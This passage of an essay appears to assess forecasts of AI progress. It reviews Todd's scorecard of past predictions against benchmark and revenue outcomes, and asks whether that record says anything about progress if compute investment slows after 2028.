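The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of building an AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI meets the target, it would have such a system at about the time most analysts expect investment to start slowing. Company leaders' forecasts have done well recently, so company targets may be better evidence than they used to be, but companies also have commercial reasons to announce ambitious dates.

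Official scenarios are more cautious. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes trajectories to 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all of them as plausible. A future in which efficiency gains made up for slower investment would count as continued progress, as would one in which investment never slowed. AI's capabilities would look the same in both futures, but the two would need different policies. For example, limits on chips would do much less to limit AI if efficiency gains were making up for slower investment.

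Nearly all these forecasts leave out the possibility that companies or governments choose a plateau. According to The Indian Express, Amodei has called for a worldwide voluntary slowdown in developing frontier models, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. A deliberate slowdown might restrict automated research as well as compute, in which case the offset calculations would not apply.

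### Who underestimated AI progress?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

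| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
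| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd had been more optimistic than most on both tests in the table. Todd did not expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030, but it came close to that level more than three years early.

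Forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to formally validate the result. By October, it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027.

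Not everyone was too cautious. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with scores at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points.

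In 2026, even short-term forecasts went out of date. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, also by Cotra, describes predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, while METR later estimated a speedup of close to 2x for Anthropic.

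Todd made two mistakes that other forecasters probably shared. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd also paid too little attention to how quickly a low test score can become a high one. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

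### Why this record says little about a plateau

Investment grew very fast throughout the period Todd reviewed, so forecasters with different views of what drives AI progress could have made the same predictions and received the same scores.

Suppose one forecaster thinks compute alone sets the pace of AI progress, as in the compute-slowdown forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, and another thinks AI research can fully replace growth in compute. While compute grows 4.5x a year, both can forecast correctly by extending the existing trend, so scores from 2025 or 2026 can't show which view is right. If compute growth fell to 1.4x a year, the first would expect progress to slow to 22% of its old pace, and the second would expect no change.

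Counting each successful forecast separately also overstates the evidence. Mathematics scores, programming scores and METR's time horizons all rose faster than expected, largely because reinforcement learning worked so well. A forecaster who guessed right about reinforcement learning could do well on all of them. That record is closer to one good prediction than to a dozen, and it doesn't show that the forecaster understands diminishing returns or compute bottlenecks.

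Because of the boom, whoever made the highest forecasts would also have scored well on most of the questions in the table, whether or not they had a good reason for them. Those forecasters might do worst in a slowdown, and a sceptic who underestimated AI in 2026 could still be right about what happens when compute stops growing quickly.

In 2024, many people wrongly thought that progress was running out because larger pre-training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains. Reasoning models then improved results faster than before. Todd notes that researchers have found a new source of progress like this every year or two, and expects them to keep doing so if compute and research talent continue to grow. The 2024 case is therefore evidence that one method can replace another while budgets rise, which is easier than doing so when investment has plateaued.

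Analysts have repeatedly underestimated spending, and forecasters have underestimated AI revenue, which helps pay for compute. The slowdown in investment growth could therefore come later than 2028, but these errors aren't evidence about how well AI progress would withstand it.

The most relevant forecasting errors concern AI's effect on research. The AI Futures Project and Greenblatt both expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. If METR is right, the feedback loop was stronger in 2026 than some of the people who had studied it most closely expected, which makes it more plausible that efficiency gains could offset slower investment growth. But this evidence, too, comes from a company whose compute was growing quickly, so part of the speed-up might disappear if that growth ended.

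Forecasters could make their views easier to test by giving two predictions for each year after 2028, one assuming compute grows 3x a year and one assuming 1.5x. The difference between the two would show how much they expect AI research to make up for slower compute growth, and the actual growth in compute would determine which prediction to score.
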